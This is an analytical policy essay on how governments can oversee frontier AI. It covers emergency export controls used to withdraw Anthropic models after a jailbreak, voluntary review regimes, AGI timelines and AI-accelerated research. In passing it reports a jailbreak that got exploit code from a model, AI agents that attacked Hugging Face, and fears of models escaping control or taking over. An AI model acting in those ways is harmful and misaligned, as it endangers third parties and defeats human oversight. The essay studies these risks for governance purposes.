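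An expiry date forces legislators to look at a trigger again. It suits computing thresholds, which probably go out of date sooner than other kinds. A divided legislature might let the protection lapse, so a sensible law would name a replacement, such as a spending threshold, that takes effect if legislators don't act. Rules that one official can easily change are also easy to abolish. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and let the commerce secretary replace it as the technology changed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

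## Can executive and emergency powers keep up with the frontier?

Officials can sometimes impose a rule as quickly as they can abolish one. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that led it to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Lutnick relied on an export law from 2018. An executive department can therefore act while a model is still new, which no legislature has managed, but it may lack the evidence to act well or the legal authority to act at all.

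### What governments can do without a new law

| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Who can review it | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's authority over federal agencies | Days to sign, often months to carry out | Courts; a later president can revoke it | Private companies, unless a statute already gives the president power over them |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law on supplying national defence | Days to weeks | Courts; Congress must renew most of it periodically | Probably a model's release, since the act mainly covers supplies and information |
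| Export-control directive | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Hours | Courts, on narrow grounds | US citizens using a model at home; foreign developers' own models |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Days | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto | Purely domestic dealings; most publications |
| Supply-chain designation or contract terms | Federal procurement law | Days for a designation, months for contracts | Courts | Companies that don't sell to the government or its contractors |
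| EU order on a general-purpose model | Article 93 of the AI Act | Probably months | EU courts | Models outside the EU market; copies people have already downloaded |

An executive order directs federal agencies, so it binds a company only where the president already has some power over it. For his 2023 order on AI, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry and require companies to fill government orders first. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. In February 2026 defence officials threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms.

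The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign interests once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it against a foreign AI company, but it is less likely to work against downloadable models, because it protects the exchange of information and a court might count model weights as information. Court rulings also take time. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act didn't authorise President Trump's tariffs, about a year after he imposed the first of them, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in a year.

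Governments can also use their position as customers. National Law Review describes how terms in federal contracts turn policy into binding duties, which then spread to the wider market. A harsher tool, the supply-chain designation, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier on the grounds that an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products.

The European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to make a developer reduce a general-purpose model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission would normally need to gather information or test the model first, and the developer can offer binding commitments instead. National regulators have moved faster under older laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age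 checks. The authority published its reasons at the start. Chinese officials can suspend a service or blacklist its provider, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

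Lutnick responded with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would otherwise be uncontrolled. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to restrict dealings with particular customers. The Anthropic letter was far broader. As quoted by News Times (2026), it required a licence before Anthropic provided either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreign citizens living in the United States, such as some of Anthropic's engineers.

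Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

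Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. He said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

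Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

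### Was the evidence good enough?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the directive before a House committee in July. When a member asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he denied that the directive was based on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that Commerce's AI testing centre, CAISI, handles such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the new safeguards and the original ones, which had prompted the ban, and found both extraordinarily strong.

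Officials didn't need to be certain before acting. Suppose suspending a model costs its users and developer $1 billion, and serious misuse would cost $50 billion. Suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of misuse by more than 2 percentage points. A broad jailbreak of Fable could have given strangers the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

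But the same calculation counts only the harm that a suspension prevents. If attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, withdrawing one model barely changes the chance of an attack. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but four members of the House, two from each party, also asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether other models had similar abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had judged all the models by one standard and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

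A pause of a few days to find out how far the jailbreak went would have been easier to defend. Officials may not have known on 12 June that the technique was narrow, but comparing Fable's answers with other models' shouldn't take 18 days.

Some of the harm fell on defenders. Losing the models weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking for the ban to end.

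Foreign developers also gained a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promised access without borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the ban. That is probably too strong, because Z.ai must have trained its model before Lutnick wrote his letter, though the ban could have affected the marketing and perhaps the release date.

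Their broader argument is better. They say a foreign government or business that has seen a US model withdrawn overnight has reason to look for alternatives, and many of those are Chinese models with open weights. These already accounted for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose between models. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. But if bans on American models push customers towards open weights, those customers will be using models that no government can withdraw.

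### Did Commerce have the power?

The legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown identifies two provisions in the letter. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Export law doesn't easily cover either the model or remote access to it. Earlier AI rules had covered model weights, whereas the June letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. Companies had also concluded from three Commerce opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export if no code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote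 Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority. This is one of the few arguments available, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. Once Lutnick lifted the controls, a judge had little left to stop, and the question of the department's authority may stay open until the next directive.

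To build in some deliberation, Congress required an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed these steps. According to S&P Global, Kessler said is-informed letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce was therefore able to move quickly, and no other department had to check its decision.

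The directive was broad but oddly targeted, because it addressed nationality more directly than danger. It covered use of the models inside Anthropic, which most product rules miss, but only by foreign citizens. An American employee could have used either model recklessly without violating it. The directive has all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with extraordinary interventions.

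### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order that was meant to prevent such confrontations. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gives security agencies 60 days to devise secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences.

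Several developers were already sharing models with the government before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to testing by CAISI's predecessor, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order added the classified threshold and gave the government a role in choosing early users. It also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Both measures help with resilience no matter which company builds the next dangerous model.

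The directive makes it hard to call the review voluntary. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step, but Spencer Fane concluded that staged access was "quietly becoming the norm".

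Outsiders can't easily judge the results. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system and listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for them, but it is harder to see why the procedure should be secret too.

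Even a well-run review would leave large gaps. The tests measure a model's cyber abilities, but not whether it could help with biological weapons or tends to escape control. The 30-day period is tied to a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months beforehand. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no planned release.

### Who influences a fast decision?

An executive order can change because one adviser objects, whereas a legislature hears from many interests in public before it acts. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the AI order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The review period fell from 90 days in that draft to 30 in the final order. Thirty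 days may be the better length, but the public had no chance to hear the arguments for either.

Companies can also use fast powers against rivals. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops its own. There is no public evidence that Amazon reported the jailbreak to gain an advantage, and reporting security problems is normally good. But if one company's report can take a competitor's product off the market within hours, officials need to test the claim themselves before they act.

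Officials may act on their own grudges. Just Security notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that the June directive was aimed at the company. The designation followed the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. It barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and Anthropic's lawsuit against it was unresolved in June. In the same article, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that giving officials a say in early access could invite "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

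The government's two positions on Anthropic are hard to reconcile. In February it treated the company as too risky for defence contractors, and in June it approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Each decision may have had its own justification, but without published criteria nobody outside government can tell whether officials were weighing security or settling a dispute.

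In September the administration turned to persuasion. After the summer's hacking incidents, technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed a commitment to police themselves, which he called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An accord like this can cover a company's internal work without a dispute over the meaning of "export". But it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

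Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The force is meant to coordinate agencies and has no regulatory powers of its own. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the force will review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other AI failures, and suggest better responses, including some under existing powers. Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

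Better notification could help, because an emergency power is useless until someone reports an emergency, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Clayton's force must also keep the United States ahead in AI, so it may hesitate to recommend stopping an American model.

### Powers prepared in advance

Rather than leave officials to improvise, a legislature can decide beforehand what they may do in an emergency and pay for the expertise they will need. Winter and Bullock (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest case for this approach in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build capacity early and leave binding rules for later.

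Their argument starts from four assumptions. AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Some government oversight is inevitable because it would have military uses. It takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start will be too late.

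If these assumptions hold, preparing costs little compared with what is at stake. Winter and Bullock would accept a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted if the other 5% could improve the outcome. They think the cost to taxpayers hardly matters, but they take the harm to innovation seriously. They therefore reject detailed rules based on predictions, citing a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also reject leaving everything to the market, partly because an unprepared government might eventually panic and regulate harshly and badly.

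The June directive fits this last warning. Commerce had a power it could use within hours, but no public standard for deciding how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. Companies shouldn't write the final standard alone, but even an imperfect one would have given officials criteria to check before they wrote to Anthropic.

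Winter and Bullock's claim that preparation would barely burden companies is more doubtful, because it assumes that officials will mostly leave the new powers alone. Emergency powers tend to stay in use. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, and the same is true of emergency regimes. Unused powers can also change behaviour, as Kessler's remark about his tools suggests. That may be welcome if it brings dangerous models to officials' attention, but companies might also comply with demands that no law supports.

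A well-written statute can limit this. The FRONTIER Act, the stalled federal bill, would let the government suspend development of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike an export letter, this power would apply before anyone outside the company could use the model, and regardless of the staff's nationality. The standard is much stricter than the one Lutnick used. A jailbreak that found minor, previously known flaws, which is how Anthropic describes this one, could hardly qualify.

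The strict standard might also exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Yet officials would have had good reason to halt that test on the first day, before they could show that a catastrophe was imminent. If their only lawful power requires proof of catastrophe, they will be tempted to stretch export law again for anything smaller.

Two levels of power would fit both cases better. Officials could order a short pause of a test or release on reasonable suspicion, if they gave the company their reasons and had government experts check the claim. A longer pause would need stronger evidence and a judge's approval, with secret evidence heard in private. Under a 14-day limit on the short pause, Commerce would have had to justify its directive to a judge on 26 June, the day it let Mythos partly return. Judges would need the power to extend a pause, since complicated incidents take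 longer to understand. For example, the reports on the Hugging Face attack came out more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

Article 93 of the EU's law resembles the second level. For some measures, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. The Commission has no equally quick first step for general-purpose models and may need one.

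A president who can already withdraw a model by letter has little reason to sign a law that adds deadlines and judicial review. The companies, however, have reason to want such a law. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory testing before release. Large developers could also afford such a process more easily than their smaller rivals, so Congress would have to check that the rules did not suit only the firms asking for them.

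## How do short timelines to AGI change the answer?

Winter and Bullock argue for preparing emergency powers on the assumption that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years. By November 2026, some forecasters thought that AI would probably become better than people at AI research in 2027, a decisive step towards AI of that importance. If they are right, Illinois's first audits and the EU's rules on high-risk uses would begin at about the same time as that step or after it.

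### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different milestones. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast when a stronger system that could automate all white-collar work will exist. Both forecasts assume that nobody, including governments and companies, deliberately slows AI development.

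The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

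The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as an example of a definition too weak to be useful, because exam scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace a professional. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but this is a target rather than a forecast. A company knows its own progress better than outsiders do, but it also has an incentive to impress investors.

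| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, as of April 2025 | Parity with people on exam questions | 95% chance by 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AGI on the panel's definition | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
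| Experts on the panel | AGI on the panel's definition | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition explain only some of the gap. AI that could automate all white-collar work would probably also meet most of the panel's definition, yet the two groups' dates are about two decades apart.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Although the panel expected AGI late, its experts on average gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would at least match that of electricity.

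### How AI could speed up AI research

Researchers at an AI company write code, run experiments, and decide which experiments are worth running. Forecasters call the last skill "research taste" and think it is the main reason companies still need human researchers. When a model takes over some of this work, the company can build the next model sooner, and that model can take over more. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

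Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how much harder research becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation of models takes 12 months to build and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next three generations would take 8 months, about 5 months and less than 4 months, and the first five would take about 31 months in total instead of 60. But if each generation also needed 1.5 times as much research as the last, every generation would still take 12 months.

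None of this requires customers to change how they work. The company needs only its staff, its computers and enough money, which investors can provide. A hospital may take four years to adopt a diagnostic tool, but an AI company can give its researchers a new model as soon as training ends. This internal deployment could therefore move the capability frontier a long way while the AI everyone else uses changes very little. Slow adoption elsewhere would give regulators extra time to deal with harms that come from adoption, but not to supervise the company's research.

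### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic has also set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The extra speed must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In a November document for prospective shareholders, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in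 its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

In that 11-week investigation, METR found that since October 2025 scores for Anthropic's models on a broad set of benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, it thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the change. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7.

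Most of this came from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and all three outperformed anything the public had seen. The AI Futures Project estimated that the index Epoch AI uses to compare models was growing by about 15 points a year in August, close to its pace over the previous two years. A regulator who watched only published scores would have seen little sign of a doubling.

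### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check METR's most important judgement, its estimate of AI's share. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's conclusions depended on them, which helps, but readers still have to trust the estimate.

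Employees' own estimates are weaker evidence. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true, one would expect the pace of progress to more than double, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, held the research back. In February, METR (2026) reported that in an experiment, software developers who had taken part in an earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers finished 4% faster. Both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because developers who relied heavily on AI tended to avoid the experiment or keep some tasks out of it. In May, METR (2026) found that survey respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but at most doubled the value of their work.

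Forecasts depend heavily on which of these numbers one believes. The AI Futures Project's simple model from August starts with the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up needed to replace human programmers at 20. With those values, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the 1.04 in METR's experiment, it would take nearly nine doublings, or about 44 months. Starting from the 12 in the Anthropic staff estimates, it would take about four months, though those estimates covered all their work and not just programming.

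Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that AI can finish much shorter tasks in their daily work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam admits that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

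Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. In their trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which is good evidence that the agents lacked research taste. But the results date from July, before Anthropic finished its strongest internal models. A company can also speed up its research a great deal by automating the checkable parts. METR itself found that people were still directing the work at Anthropic and mostly using AI as an assistant.

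An earlier acceleration also had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before answering. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the first year of such models, so they can't easily explain the later change, though another advance of that kind might.

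The forecasters' record is also a reason for caution. According to FutureSearch, which tracks such predictions, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier at the start of 2026. In August they thought AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, but by November they thought it was five months ahead. Even in their most aggressive forecast, the acceleration they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. Forecasters sensibly change their minds when the evidence changes, but a legislature can't rewrite a statute every time a forecast moves by three years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and concluded that none was especially reliable, though all had shortened their estimates.

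### Legislate now

Very short timelines strengthen the case for legislating now, as some people argue, because AI may change faster than laws can take effect. But they weaken the case for relying on a new statute alone, unless its main duties apply within weeks of signing. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 would bind companies in January 2028 if it moved as fast as California's SB 53, and at the end of 2028 if it took as long as Illinois's law. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive before either date.

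The law's content would matter as much as its speed. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. If that power covered only public release, it would miss the models METR examined. The audits of AI-led research in the planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would be better targeted. The rewrite would also override only weaker state laws, so stricter state rules could stay in place while Congress caught up.

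### Slow the frontier

Others would rather gain time than rush to legislate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed one.

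Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended, and they fear that China could steal the method for training one. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

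A slowdown needs a measure of speed that companies can't easily game. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed one based on pretraining. It would track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This is simple, but it would miss gains from later training, such as those behind GPT-5. Governments could instead limit the computing power companies use to develop models. That would be easier to check, though companies would still benefit from better methods, including any that AI discovered.

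A voluntary slowdown also depends on knowing what rivals are doing in private. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn a good deal in 11 weeks if a company lets them in. But METR examined only one company, and nobody has investigated a developer that opposes a slowdown in this way.

### Prepare for either outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether timelines are short or long. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating AI in a few companies.

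The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers AI far more dangerous than they do, agrees that a plan has to work in both cases. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

Fewer policies suit both short and long timelines than this agreement suggests. Better security for model weights, early incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers are useful on any timeline. Repairing hospital computers is also useful, but it would deal with only some of the consequences if the main danger in 2027 is a model that its own developer can't control. A pause doesn't suit both, because it would help most on short timelines and have the greatest downsides on long ones.

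### What probability justifies acting early?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose a legislature must either pass a rule now or wait. If timelines turn out to be long, the early rule costs R, in lost products and wasted paperwork. If they turn out to be short, waiting costs L, the harm that the rule would have prevented. Let p be the probability of short timelines. The expected cost of acting now is (1 − p) × R, and the expected cost of waiting is p × L. Acting now is better when:

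p > R / (R + L)

If a late rule does 20 times as much harm as a premature one (R = 1, L = 20), the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the two do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

This assumes the rule works perfectly. If it prevents only a share e of the harm, L becomes e × L in the formula and the threshold rises. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Cost of a late rule, if a premature one costs 1 | Threshold if the rule prevents all the harm | Threshold if it prevents a quarter |
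|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 17% |

Someone who accepts the panel's forecast and someone who accepts Lifland's could therefore both support a cheap rule to prevent a large harm, but they would disagree about an expensive rule that might not work.

One objection is that nobody has a sound basis for these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say this about the probability of catastrophe, and Lifland's median date moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. The size of the harm is just as uncertain, since L can be set arbitrarily high if it stands for human extinction. At L = 1,000 the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the formula would then justify almost any rule that might help.

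Another objection is that a rule can worsen other risks. A licence that only a few large companies could afford might leave every bank dependent on the same supplier, and a pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. Some of these harms can be counted as a higher R, which raises the threshold. With R at 5 and L at 20, it is 20% instead of 5%. But if the rule did more harm than good even on short timelines, it would not be justified however likely short timelines were.

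These objections make the formula unsuitable for producing an answer, but waiting is still not neutral. A legislator who does nothing because they refuse to estimate p is acting as though p were below the threshold. The calculation works better in reverse, to find how likely short timelines would have to be before someone supported a given rule. Someone might support making companies tell officials how much of their research they have automated if that likelihood were only a few per cent, but support a long pause only if it were far higher.

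Waiting also does less harm when better evidence is on the way. METR's investigation took less than three months and changed several forecasters' minds. A legislature could reasonably delay an expensive restriction for a few months to see whether investigations at other companies had similar findings, as long as it passed the cheap reporting rules in the meantime and those rules produced the evidence.

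### Could AI speed up its own diffusion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society has time depends on obstacles slowing the adoption of AI, and an advanced enough AI might remove some of them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that it couldn't remove the important ones, which lie outside the AI system. Drugs would still have to go through human trials, and banks would still have to decide what their software may do with customers' money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think society can control how much power it gives AI systems.

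They also have some evidence that social effects are harder to predict than technical ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an essay predicting what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

The other answer is that a capable enough AI would do the work of adoption. It could connect itself to a hospital's records, write down what staff know, and train them. AI might also spread without some existing firms adopting it, because new competitors would have built their whole business around it. Lifland expects progress after AI can replace human programmers to be faster than his group's model predicts, mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

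Both answers may be right about different obstacles. Suppose that, of the hospital's four years, one goes on software, one on training and two on testing the tool with patients. If AI did the first two jobs ten times as fast but couldn't speed up the third, adoption would take 2.2 years. That is nearly twice as fast, but still much slower than adoption inside an AI company. An advertising agency doesn't need to test tools with patients, so the same AI might reorganise it in weeks.

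People also decide how long some obstacles to adoption last. A government worried about foreign competition might shorten drug trials without waiting to learn whether that was safe. If adoption sped up sharply, the change would probably appear first in work with few legal or physical checks, such as software and marketing, so a regulator could watch those fields for early warning. But a regulator watching only customers would not learn what a developer's unreleased models were doing.
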